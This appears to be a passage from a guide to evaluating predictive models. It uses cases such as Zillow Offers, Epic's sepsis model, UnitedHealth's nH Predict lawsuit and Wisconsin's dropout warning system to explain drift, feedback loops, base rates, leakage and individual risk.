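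The company was also buying homes much faster than it could learn from sales what they were worth. According to Michigan Public (2021), it bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032, or about one for every three it bought.

When it announced the closure, Zillow (2021) reported a write-down of about $304 million on homes it had bought in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter and planned to cut about a quarter of its workforce. In its annual report, the company reported write-downs of $407.9 million for the year and a pre-tax loss of $881.5 million in the division that contained Zillow Offers.

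Even Zillow's forecast of its losses was too high. In a letter to shareholders the following February, Zillow (2022) reported that it was selling the remaining homes faster and on better terms than it had projected. Its fourth-quarter inventory losses were also lower than it had expected, according to its results.

How much the model was to blame is still disputed. Barton blamed the volatility of the price forecasts, and the annual report also lists a shortage of capacity, labour and supplies. Investors who sued the company instead claim that managers, anxious to catch up with competitors, raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, according to court orders reproduced in a petition to the US Supreme Court (Zillow, 2026). Purchases more than doubled in a quarter. The investors also allege that Zillow pushed down what it paid contractors until many of them turned work away, which left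 it with a backlog of unrenovated homes.

An earlier order from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington (2022) described more of the alleged events. The model had been underestimating how fast prices were rising, so Zillow missed its buying targets. In June 2021 Zillow announced an update that let the Zestimate react faster to the market. From about the same time until August, managers allegedly added an average of 4% to 8% to offers across all markets.

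No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true. But Zillow argued on appeal, in part, that it had not revealed the "manual overlays" until later in November 2021, which suggests that the dispute is more about their effect than their existence. If the overlays were as large as the investors claim, they were about the size of the loss per home that Zillow expected in the fourth quarter. The company's lawyers deny fraud and maintain that it disclosed the risks of a venture that did not work out, according to KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal on 5 October 2026, and RISMedia's *Court Report* (2026) quotes a lawyer for the investors who looks forward to a trial.

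On this evidence, the forecasts seem partly to blame for the loss, as do the managers who staked so much money on them. Popular accounts of an algorithm that ruined a business leave out the managers' role. An organisation that lets staff adjust a model's output should store the original output next to the final decision. Otherwise it will have trouble working out afterwards whether the model or the adjustment was wrong.

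### When good treatment looks like low risk

Zillow's market changed mostly for reasons outside the company. In medicine, a model can fail because somebody starts to act on it.

The standard example is a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana and colleagues describe it in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). One of the models learned the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often than other patients, because doctors regarded their pneumonia as dangerous and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well.

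Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of asthmatic patients die with ordinary care and 5% with intensive care, while 10% of other patients die. Because most of the asthmatics in the records had intensive care, the model predicts a death rate of about 5% for them. If a hospital sent asthmatics home because of this prediction, they would lose the intensive care that kept the rate low, and their death rate would rise towards 20%. As in the bail example, an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem.

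The problem here is the one Zhang and Coston gave their language models. It differs from selective labels because nearly every patient has a recorded outcome.

The researchers noticed the asthma rule because one of their methods produced rules that a person could read. A neural network was more accurate than logistic regression, a simpler method, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77. They still preferred logistic regression for use on patients, because the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that was both accurate and readable, and found that it also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk.

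A doctor can delete or reverse such a rule, but the records don't contain the correct number to replace it with, because hardly any asthmatics went without intensive care and those who did were probably unusual. An organisation that finds a pattern like this should ask staff what they normally do for such people, and should not use the model for that decision until it has better evidence.

### How a prediction can create its own evidence

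A feedback loop arises when a model's predictions affect the data that people later use to judge or retrain it. Suppose two districts, North and South, have equal crime, but the police have recorded 60 incidents in North and 40 in South because of where officers went in the past.

1. The model ranks the districts by recorded incidents and puts North first.
2. The one available patrol goes to North and records five incidents. It would have found five in South as well.
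3. The police add the five to North's total. South's total stays at 40 because nobody was there to look.
4. The next day the model ranks the districts again, and North is further ahead.

| | North | South | North's share of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After 10 days | 110 | 40 | 73% |
| After 30 days | 210 | 40 | 84% |
| After 100 days | 560 | 40 | 93% |

A manager who checked the model's predictions against new records would find that it was right every day.

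Sending patrols in proportion to the records is less extreme, but it doesn't correct the error. If North gets 60% of the patrols, it will produce about 60% of the new records, so its share will tend to stay where it started. Now suppose North really has slightly more crime, so that a patrol finds 11 incidents there for every 10 in South. That difference would justify sending North about 52% of the patrols. But North already gets 60%, so it produces 62% of the new records and is then sent still more patrols.

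In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Ensign and colleagues compared this process to drawing coloured balls from an urn. The colour drawn determines which district the patrol visits, and each crime found there adds another ball of that colour. When one district has even slightly more crime, it eventually gets nearly all the patrols. Residents can report crimes whether or not a patrol is nearby, so their reports weaken the loop, though they do not remove it.

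Ensign and colleagues propose correcting for this by giving less weight to discoveries in places where the police were likely to be anyway. In the example, 60 incidents from 60 patrols and 40 from 40 both come to one per patrol, so the districts look equal again. The correction needs a record of where patrols went, and it cannot help with a district that the police never visit.

*Performative Prediction*, by Perdomo and colleagues (2020), gives a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. Suppose a bank charges more interest to people it expects to default, and the higher payments cause some of them to default. If the actual default rate is 10% plus half the predicted rate, a bank that first predicts 10% will see 15% of borrowers default. It retrains the model and predicts 15%, and now 17.5% default. With further retraining, both figures rise by smaller and smaller steps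 towards 20%, where the prediction would match the result.

Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. The model is the best fit to the data that appears when it is in use, so retraining on that data gives back the same model. They prove that repeated retraining settles at such a point if the cases respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex. In the bank's case, each extra percentage point of predicted risk adds half a percentage point to the default rate. If it added more than one, the predictions would keep climbing.

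At 20%, the bank's model is perfectly calibrated, but its own predictions cause half of the defaults it predicts. Someone who checked only the accuracy figures would see no problem.

The evidence that such loops can occur is much stronger than the evidence on how large they are. Ensign and colleagues used mathematics and simulations, so a police force cannot use their results to work out how much a loop has changed its own records. In 2025, Liu and colleagues collected evidence on the first half of the loop, the effect of predictions on what happens to people, and the results vary a great deal.

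In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that used student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. A model trained on the advised students would therefore underestimate the risk of dropping out without advice by about seven points on average. A study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested that it had little or no effect. Predictions can change later data in this way only if people act on them, and in a pilot that gave some employment caseworkers a tool for choosing programmes for jobseekers, the caseworkers largely ignored its suggestions.

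Larger effects are harder to attribute to a single cause. Pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state introduced a risk assessment for defendants, but Liu and colleagues caution that such tools are often introduced alongside other reforms. None of these results, as Liu and colleagues report them, shows how the changed outcomes affect a model retrained on them. An organisation therefore cannot rely on published work to estimate the feedback loop between its own system's decisions and later training data, but it can measure that loop by leaving a random share of cases outside the system's influence.

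### Why every defence is late or incomplete

If developers choose test records at random, the records come from the same months as the training data, so the test can't detect drift. It is better to train on earlier cases and test on later ones, leaving a gap between them to allow for the time it takes to learn outcomes. For example, a model that predicts default within a year and launches in January 2026 can learn only from loans made before January 2025, so the test should impose the same delay. Even then, the test covers only changes that have already happened. Zillow also tested on historical data, but then faced market conditions that its data did not include.

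After launch, the quickest check is to compare incoming features with those in the training data. This can reveal new kinds of applicant or a redesigned form within days. It cannot detect a change in P(Y|X) alone, and it produces many false alarms. If an office checks 50 features a month with a 5% false alarm rate, it should expect two or three false alarms every month when nothing has changed. Staff soon stop reading the alerts. It helps to monitor the few features that matter most to the decision, and to consider how large a change is as well as whether chance could explain it.

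A lender can detect a change in how features relate to outcomes only from the outcomes themselves, which arrive late. If it makes 100 loans a month and seven of them normally default, it would see eleven or more defaults by chance in about one month in eleven. To be confident that the default rate had risen from 7% to 11%, it would need several months of loans, plus the year it takes to learn each loan's outcome. By then it would have made over a thousand more loans using the old model.

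Acting on predictions also makes it harder to compare them with outcomes. If a hospital treats the patients whom a model flags and saves them, the records will make the model look too pessimistic. When an organisation refuses an applicant, it has no outcome to compare with the prediction. The organisation therefore has to log what it did in each case and keep a random control group.

Retraining is the usual response to drift. Recent cases are more relevant but fewer, so a model trained only on last month's cases may fit noise rather than a trend. A model that reacts quickly to rising prices can also overshoot when the rise slows. It is unclear whether Zillow's June 2021 update overshot in this way, but anyone who makes a model react faster after it has lagged behind runs that risk.

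Retraining on data that the system produced is more dangerous, because it can make an error permanent. In the policing example, a model retrained every night would keep sending patrols to North, with more confidence. The bank's model would settle at 20%. The new training data should at least include some cases that the old model did not choose, such as patrols sent to districts at random. The developer should also test the new model on those cases separately.

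An organisation also needs to agree in advance on a stop condition, a result that will suspend the system. Zillow had something like one in its 2% limit, and its second-quarter profit was almost three times that. The error was a warning about the forecasts even though it made money. But that September Jeremy Wacksman, the chief operating officer, attributed a good part of the profit to rising house prices and described some of the other gains to investors as "durable". A stop condition should therefore apply to unexpected gains as well as losses, and someone who does not depend on the system's growth should have the authority to enforce it.

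Stopping a model also takes time. Zillow announced on 18 October 2021 that it would sign no more contracts to buy homes that year, but it still had to buy the homes already under contract. Most of the further losses it forecast in November were on those homes. A benefits office that suspends a fraud model still has to deal with the claims the model has already stopped. The limit should be tight enough to allow for cases already under way when somebody notices it has been crossed.

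## Testing a claim that a system is accurate

Suppose a company offers a benefits office a fraud model that it says is 95% accurate. Even if the figure is true, the office may have little idea what will happen to its claimants until it converts the figure into numbers of people.

### From a percentage to people

Suppose the office receives 100,000 claims, of which 2% are ineligible. The model flags 90% of the ineligible claims and 5% of the eligible ones.

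| | Ineligible | Eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 4,900 | 6,700 |
| Passed | 200 | 93,100 | 93,300 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The model is right about 94,900 claims (1,800 + 93,100), so its accuracy is 94.9%. But only 1,800 of the 6,700 claims it flags are ineligible, a hit rate of 27%. A program that flagged no claims would never find an ineligible one, but it would be right about 98,000 claims, giving it a higher accuracy of 98%.

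The hit rate is low because eligible claims outnumber ineligible ones by 49 to 1, so 5% of the eligible claims is a larger number than 90% of the ineligible ones. If b is the base rate, s the share of ineligible claims that the model catches, and f the share of eligible claims that it wrongly flags, then:

hit rate = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

With s at 90% and f at 5%, the formula gives these hit rates:

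| Base rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 82% |
| 2% | 27% |
| 0.2% | 3% |

Developers sometimes build a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes, because rare outcomes are hard to learn from. The company could then truthfully report a hit rate of 95% for a model whose hit rate at the office would be 27%. *Transforming sepsis management*, a medical review, warns that this balancing strongly affects reported performance.

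Whether 27% is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged claim. If a clerk spends ten minutes reading each file, the office finds about one ineligible claim in every four files, compared with one in fifty if it picked files at random. If the office stops the payment at once, as HMRC did with Child Benefit, 4,900 eligible people lose their income.

### Which measure a decision needs

| Measure | Question it answers | When it matters |
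|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What share of all cases did the model get right? | Both outcomes are common and both errors are about equally bad |
| AUC | How often does a random case with the outcome score above a random case without it? | Comparing models that rank the same cases |
| Calibration | Do about 20% of people scored at 20% have the outcome? | The probability itself enters the decision, as in setting an interest rate |
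| Hit rate | What share of flagged cases were rightly flagged? | A flag burdens the person or takes up staff time |
| Share caught (sensitivity) | What share of the cases with the outcome did the model flag? | A missed case does serious harm |

Developers of predictive models often quote AUC, which doesn't account for the base rate. If the fraud model gives only a yes or a no, and ties count as half, its AUC is 0.925 in every row of the base-rate table, including the one where 97% of flags are wrong. AUC also covers the whole ranking, whereas an office that can investigate only 500 claims needs to know how many of the top 500 are ineligible.

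Calibration matters when an organisation sets its threshold by weighing the two errors. If the office would accept four needless checks to find one ineligible claim, it should check every claim with at least a 20% chance of being ineligible. But if the model is badly calibrated and only 5% of claims scored at 20% are ineligible, the office will make 19 needless checks for each ineligible claim it finds among them. Good calibration is not enough by itself. If 2% of all claims are ineligible, a model that gave every claim a 2% chance would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the office choose which ones to check.

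### When the answer leaks into the test

Leakage occurs when a model has information during testing that it will not have in use, or that gives away the answer. For example, a benefits file might include the date of a fraud interview, which staff enter only once they suspect something. A model trained on old files will learn to associate an interview date with an ineligible claim. It will do very well on other old files but badly on new claims, where the field is always empty. Leakage can also occur when the same claimant appears in both the training and the test records, since the model may have memorised her details instead of learning patterns that apply to other claimants.

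Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reviews that had found leakage in a total of 329 papers across 17 scientific fields. The survey counts only papers in which somebody found leakage, so it doesn't measure how common leakage is. It covers research papers, not commercial products.

Researchers had reported that complex machine learning far outperformed logistic regression at predicting civil wars. In a case study, Kapoor and Narayanan reran the analyses and found leakage in every paper that made this claim. Once they corrected it, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression.

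Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet", which they believe would have exposed the leakage in each case. A buyer who cannot get the code can ask the seller when each input is added to the record. The buyer can also ask the seller to rebuild some old files as they stood on the day of the decision and run the model on them.

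### The Epic sepsis model, old and new

Developers usually test a model on their own data first. An external validation, in which other people test the model on cases from somewhere else, can produce very different results.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that hospitals try to catch early. In the late 2010s Epic, an American maker of hospital record systems, released a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, and claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals used it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers published an external validation that put the AUC at 0.63, according to Wang and colleagues. Random guessing would score 0.5. Liu and colleagues report that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

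The model's AUC also varies between evaluations, and 0.63 is only one result. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in external validations have ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's claimed range.

Epic's figures may differ from other people's partly because the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already. In a test, an alert for that patient would count as a correct prediction of sepsis, but the doctor might learn nothing new from it. The fraud-interview example is similar.

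Those results describe a model that some hospitals have since replaced. Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own records. More than 100 organisations still used the original in August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. They used the scores the model had produced live, and compared the health systems at the threshold where each caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the test.

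| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patients in the test who developed sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold score that caught 60% of them | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Hit rate at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This time the results largely matched Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The new version outperformed the old one at every site. The old version's hit rates at these sites were between 7% and 14%. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower hit rate than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer among its patients. The thresholds also differ so much between hospitals that one hospital could not safely use another's. At Michigan, Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught well under 60% of cases.

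The hit rate also depends on what counts as a correct alert. In the table, each patient counts once, and an alert is correct if sepsis follows at any time during the stay. Wong and colleagues also calculated the rate by counting every score above the threshold, with a new score every 15 minutes, and requiring sepsis to follow within four hours. That hit rate was only 2% to 4%. The whole-stay figure is useful to a hospital choosing patients for a watch list, but a nurse deciding whether to leave another patient to respond to an alert needs the four-hour figure.

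The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model can't give a reliable score in that hour without one. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If those cases are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

The researchers identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics, so the test left out cases that nobody treated, and an alert could prompt the orders that made it look correct. The sepsis rate did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, which suggests that the distortion from alerts was small. The researchers also did not examine whether fewer patients died.

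### Testing only where somebody looked

Selective labels can also leave an accuracy figure incomplete. Suppose the benefits office investigates only the 6,700 claims that its model flags. It will learn what share of those claims are ineligible, but it cannot learn that the model catches 90% of all ineligible claims, because the 200 that the model missed are among the 93,300 claims nobody investigated.

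The office could check 1,000 of the unflagged claims at random. It would expect to find about two ineligible ones, from which it could conclude only that the model probably missed between about 20 and 670 in total. The model could therefore be catching anywhere from 73% to 99% of the ineligible claims. A seller who quotes the share caught should be able to explain how anyone looked for missed cases and how many unflagged claims they checked.

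### The 90% error rate of nH Predict

Critics' figures can be wrong in the same way. People often repeat that UnitedHealth Group, an American insurer, denies care to elderly patients using an AI that is wrong 90% of the time. The tool, nH Predict, is made by naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. It predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home, by comparing him with six million others in a database. The elderly patients in the claim belong to Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to America's public health insurance for older people.

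The figure comes from a lawsuit by the estates of two patients. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth knew the model had "a 90% error rate". Later, it bases this rate on an allegation that over 90% of denials are reversed, either by the insurer on appeal or by a federal administrative judge. It makes that allegation "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something a client believes but can't yet prove. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) replaced the original and repeats the 90% figure.

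The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, so the 90% success rate on appeal covers only the denials that somebody challenged. If patients appealed two of every 1,000 denials, nobody would have reviewed the other 998. The complaint's footnote for the 0.2% also cites a study of the wrong kind of insurance, the marketplace plans created by the Affordable Care Act rather than Medicare Advantage.

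People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so appealed denials may not represent all denials. An insurer may also reverse a decision because the doctor sends new documents, and a failed appeal does not prove that the denial was right. UnitedHealth rejected an appeal for Gene Lokken, the 91-year-old after whom the case is named, so a test that counts only reversed denials as errors would count his denial as correct.

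The tool's output is also a length of stay, so its error should be measured in days, but even that measure could mislead. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted days. If so, the tool would score very well on an accuracy test because staff made actual stays match its predictions.

In June 2026, the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) published better data on appeals in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026) gives the main figures for June 2024. Nineteen insurance groups denied 12% of requests to admit a patient to a skilled nursing facility. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

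At those rates, 180 of every 1,000 denials would be appealed and 171 reversed. If a reversal means that the denial was wrong, at least 17% of the denials were wrong. If every unchallenged denial was also wrong, the figure would be 99%. Even the lower figure is bad, because it means that about one in six patients who were refused a place should have had one, and critics could make that argument without the 90% figure.

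According to the American Hospital Association, naviHealth handled half of the requests for nursing home admission and denied 14% of them, while insurers denied 11% of the requests they handled themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients or doctors appealed. These figures cover only admissions, whereas the lawsuit is mostly about ending care that has already begun. They also do not show what part nH Predict played.

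UnitedHealth says that only medical directors make coverage decisions, and that staff use the tool to suggest care and help families plan, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). UnitedHealth Group denies the 90% allegation in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September. It also objects that some of the denial data seem to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market instead of its own plans.

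No court has decided who is right. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law barred most of the claims, but he let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether the technology was meant to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. According to the September filing, the court has not certified a class, so the case does not yet formally represent other patients. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes the case as moving towards certification.

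Even if the families win, the case might not establish an error rate. Tunheim wrote that the court "need only review insurance documents" to resolve the two remaining claims, because they depend on what the company promised. To measure how often the denials are wrong, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of them, including those that nobody appealed, without seeing the tool's prediction.

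### Accurate warnings that may not have helped

Even an accurate model improves outcomes only if the organisation acts differently because of its predictions and those actions work.

Wisconsin has run a Dropout Early Warning System since 2012. It uses more than 40 features, such as test scores, family income and school size, to predict whether each pupil aged roughly 10 to 14 will finish high school on time. High school counsellors mainly use the predictions to decide which new pupils to look at first. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues evaluated the system with nearly ten years of data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023).

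The predictions sorted pupils well. About 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time. Most of those labelled high-risk did too (70%), but they were about ten times as likely as the low-risk group not to graduate on time.

The two groups differed from the start, so comparing them cannot show whether the warnings helped. The researchers instead used a regression discontinuity design, which was possible because the system turns a continuous score into risk categories. Pupils just on either side of a cut-off are almost identical except for the label. If the high-risk label leads to useful help, graduation rates should jump on that side of the cut-off.

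The researchers estimated that the higher-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%. The warnings may therefore have helped considerably or not at all. The result was still uncertain when the researchers looked only at schools that actively used the system. The estimate also applies only to pupils near a cut-off, and a label could affect pupils at much higher risk differently.

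One possible explanation is that schools lacked the money or guidance to help pupils after a warning. Earlier randomised trials were not much more encouraging. In one trial of 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, early warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no effect on the other outcomes measured.

Perdomo and colleagues then tested whether schools needed individual scores at all by comparing the full model with one that used only facts about schools and districts, such as budgets and average incomes. Adding information about individual pupils improved the predictions only slightly, because pupils in the same school had fairly similar chances of graduating whatever their test scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. The researchers conclude that directing help to struggling schools would raise graduation rates at least as much as directing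 it to pupils the model rates as high-risk, and would be cheaper and easier to explain. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it would also be "a much more actionable way" to improve graduation.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that help works equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. If an expensive programme works only for the few pupils about to drop out, finding those individuals matters again. The comparison is also a calculation, and no state has tried the two policies side by side. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying the conclusion to places such as New York City, where schools and neighbourhoods may be very different. Their evidence is still a good reason to ask what an individual score adds before paying for one, because in Wisconsin finding the pupils at risk seems to have been easier than helping them.

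### What to ask about any accuracy figure

These questions apply to a critic's figure as much as to a seller's.

1. Out of 1,000 of our own cases, how many would the system flag, and how many of those rightly? The answer needs the organisation's own base rate and the threshold it will use. If nobody knows the base rate, check a random sample of cases first.

2. Who ran the test, on whose cases, and on which version? A bad result for an old version is not evidence against the new one, and a good result for the new version does not help a hospital that still runs the old one.

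3. Could the model have had every input on the day of the decision? Ask for the date on which each one enters the record.

4. What counted as a correct prediction, and who was left out? Ask whether the test counted people or alerts, and how soon the outcome had to follow.

5. How did anyone learn the truth about cases that the system passed, or that nobody appealed? If nobody did, ask for the highest and lowest figures that the missing cases allow.

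6. How well does something simpler do? Compare the system with flagging nobody, with a short list of rules, and with an average for the school or district.

7. What happened to people after staff began to act on the predictions? A randomised trial is the best evidence, and a comparison around a cut-off is a reasonable substitute. If the seller has only an AUC, the organisation should plan to measure the effect itself.

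## Asking what a score says about one person

An accuracy figure summarises thousands of cases, so it cannot show whether a model is right about one defendant or patient. If a well-calibrated model gives a defendant a 30% risk of missing court, about 30 of every 100 defendants with that score miss court, but the score cannot show whether he will be among them. The score also depends on which facts about him the court happened to record.

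### The group behind the number

Suppose a court wants to know the risk for Daniel, who is 22, has a job and has missed a court date. The court has records of 1,000 released defendants under 25.

| Features the court uses | Past defendants who share them | Missed court | Daniel's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Under 25, has a job | 400 | 72 | 18% |
| Under 25, has a job, missed court before | 100 | 40 | 40% |

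Each percentage is correct for its group, but Daniel belongs to all three groups and to many others, and no one can tell from the records alone which group gives his real risk. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference class problem. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, even write that "truly individual risks do not exist", because choosing different features produces a different group and so a different risk.

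More features often make a score more useful. A court that knows about earlier missed dates can send reminders to the 100 people in the last row instead of all 1,000. But each added feature shrinks the group. When 40 of 100 people miss court, the group's true rate is probably between 31% and 50%. If a few more features left only ten people, four of whom missed court, the range would be 17% to 69%. With enough features, Daniel would be alone in his group, and the court would have no past cases to learn from.

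To score a combination of features that hardly anyone in the records had, models usually assume a pattern, for example that an earlier missed court date multiplies everyone's odds of missing court by the same amount. That pattern may not hold for small groups, including people like Daniel.

Daniel can't dispute that 40 of those 100 people missed court, but he can point out something that puts him in a different group, such as that he was in hospital on the day of his earlier hearing. If the system has no field for that, his score will stay at 40%.

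### Chance and ignorance

Someone who tosses a fair coin knows the probability of heads but still can't predict the result. If the coin is bent and nobody has tossed it before, the probability is also unknown, though a few hundred tosses would give a good estimate. Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from chance in the outcome aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from not knowing the right model epistemic. A 30% risk score can involve a great deal of both.

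More records reduce only part of the uncertainty in a person's score. Barreñada and colleagues separate the error caused by having too few records from the error caused by the choice of model and by the setting. Competent statisticians would build different models, and hospitals measure things differently and treat different patients.

What counts as chance also depends on which features the court records. If it records only age, the difference between young defendants who miss court and those who don't looks like luck, but the table shows that earlier missed dates explain part of it. One might therefore hope that a detailed enough record would remove most of the luck.

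The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could use data from a child's early years to predict later outcomes. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) describes how 160 teams used data from a long-running American study of children born around 2000. The data covered 4,242 families and included almost 13,000 variables collected between the child's birth and age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers then compared the predictions with the actual outcomes, which they had withheld from the teams.

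The best models explained about 20% of the variation in school grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in each of the other four outcomes. They did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

A few thousand families is a small sample for modern machine learning. Savcisens and colleagues (2023) later trained a model on Danish registers covering millions of people, and it predicted early death better than existing methods. However, early death is a different outcome from those in the American study, and a model can outperform other methods without being nearly certain about any one person. Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from the American study and concluded that many life outcomes will remain hard to predict even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

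The Challenge doesn't show that every outcome is this hard to predict. Whether a borrower will miss next month's payment is probably easier to predict than how a nine-year-old will be doing at 15. But a seller who claims to predict someone's life years ahead should at least have to beat a four-variable model.

### Can one person have a margin of error?

Psychologists have argued about whether risk scores are meaningful for individuals since 2007, when Hart, Michie and Cooke criticised the scoring tools that courts and hospitals use to assess the risk of violence. They accepted that the tools had some value for groups, but calculated margins of error for individuals so wide "as to render risk estimates virtually meaningless". Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, sets out their reasoning to refute it.

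One category of a widely used tool for predicting violence contained 111 people, of whom 17% were later violent. A standard formula gives a range of about 11% to 25% for the true rate in such a group. Hart, Michie and Cooke then ran the same formula with a group size of one and got a range of about 1% to 86%. The ranges for the other categories were also very wide, so the tool seemed unable to distinguish one person's risk from another's.

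Setting the group size to one discards the data from the other 110 people. Mossman shows the mistake with an example from the original argument, a card game that a player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond. The player's chance of winning is 75%, because three-quarters of the cards are not diamonds. The formula with a group size of one gives a range of 12% to 99%, which would be reasonable only for someone who didn't know what was in a pack of cards.

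Other researchers replied in 2010 that an interval for a single yes-or-no outcome is uninformative by definition. A person either will or won't be violent, so a range that contains the outcome with 95% certainty must include both possibilities whenever the risk is between 5% and 95%. A tool that reliably sorted people into one group with a 10% risk and another with a 90% risk would be better than anything courts have now, yet everyone's interval would still run from zero to one.

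Hart and Cooke (2013), in *Another Look at the (Im‐)Precision of Individual Risk Estimates*, tried again with a standard statistical method and data on 90 sex offenders. The ranges around individual risk estimates again overlapped almost completely. But the sample was small, and Mossman points out that such ranges narrow as the sample grows.

In Mossman's own example, two sisters inherit nine jars of pennies and bet on whether the next penny drawn was minted in Denver. After 111 draws from one jar, Mary estimates that 17% of the pennies in that jar are from Denver. She would therefore pay up to 17 cents for a ticket that wins a dollar if the next penny is from Denver, and that price is sensible even though she has no idea which penny will come out. Mossman argues that a risk score likewise helps somebody decide what to do while the outcome is uncertain, and doesn't have to predict the outcome.

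He seems clearly right about the mathematics. People sensibly use group rates to make decisions about their own lives. For example, a man of 50 who learns that half the people with his diagnosis die within five years might decide against an annuity that starts at 65.

Several of the critics' worries still hold. The group must resemble the person, and Mossman accepts that people with the same score reoffend at different rates in different places. The two sisters in his example also reach different probabilities from the same draws. Kathy knows that the share of Denver pennies changed steadily from jar to jar, so she uses all nine jars to estimate each one. She puts the share in this jar at 16% to 24%, so she would gladly buy Mary's ticket for 17 cents.

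Locking people up on the principles of rational betting also raises a moral objection, which Mossman says he shares. An insurer that misjudges one customer can make up the loss on others, but a court's accuracy on average does nothing for a man it detains unnecessarily.

### How much people in one risk group differ

Suppose 35% of the people in a court's highest risk group miss court. Perhaps each person would miss about 35% of the time. Or perhaps a quarter would miss less than 20% of the time and another quarter more than half. A judge might detain everyone in the first case but hesitate in the second. If each person appears in the records only once, the two cases look identical.

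Lum, Dunson and Johndrow (2021), in *Closer than they appear*, used Kentucky records to try to determine how much people with the same recorded features differ in their risk of missing court. They think the 2007 statistical argument was badly formulated but raised a good question about individuals. Their data covered about 463,000 arrests between mid-2014 and 2018 that ended in release, and many people appeared more than once. If some people miss court repeatedly while others with the same recorded features always turn up, those features must omit something relevant. The model therefore adjusted each person's risk up or down, and the researchers estimated how large these adjustments typically were.

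The state's tool sorted defendants into six groups. In 2018, the share who missed court rose from 8% in the lowest group to 36% in each of the top two. But risk varied so much within each group that, according to the model, a person's own risk had only a 25% chance of falling in the range for his assigned group. The researchers tried two other ways of drawing the groups, and the better one raised this to 39%.

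Those percentages sound worse than they are. The middle groups cover narrow ranges, such as 11% to 15%, so a person placed in that group whose own risk is 17% counts as misplaced, although the error is trivial. The tool also did better at the bottom of the scale, where a person placed in the lowest group had a 61% chance of belonging there and a 9% chance of belonging in one of the top three groups.

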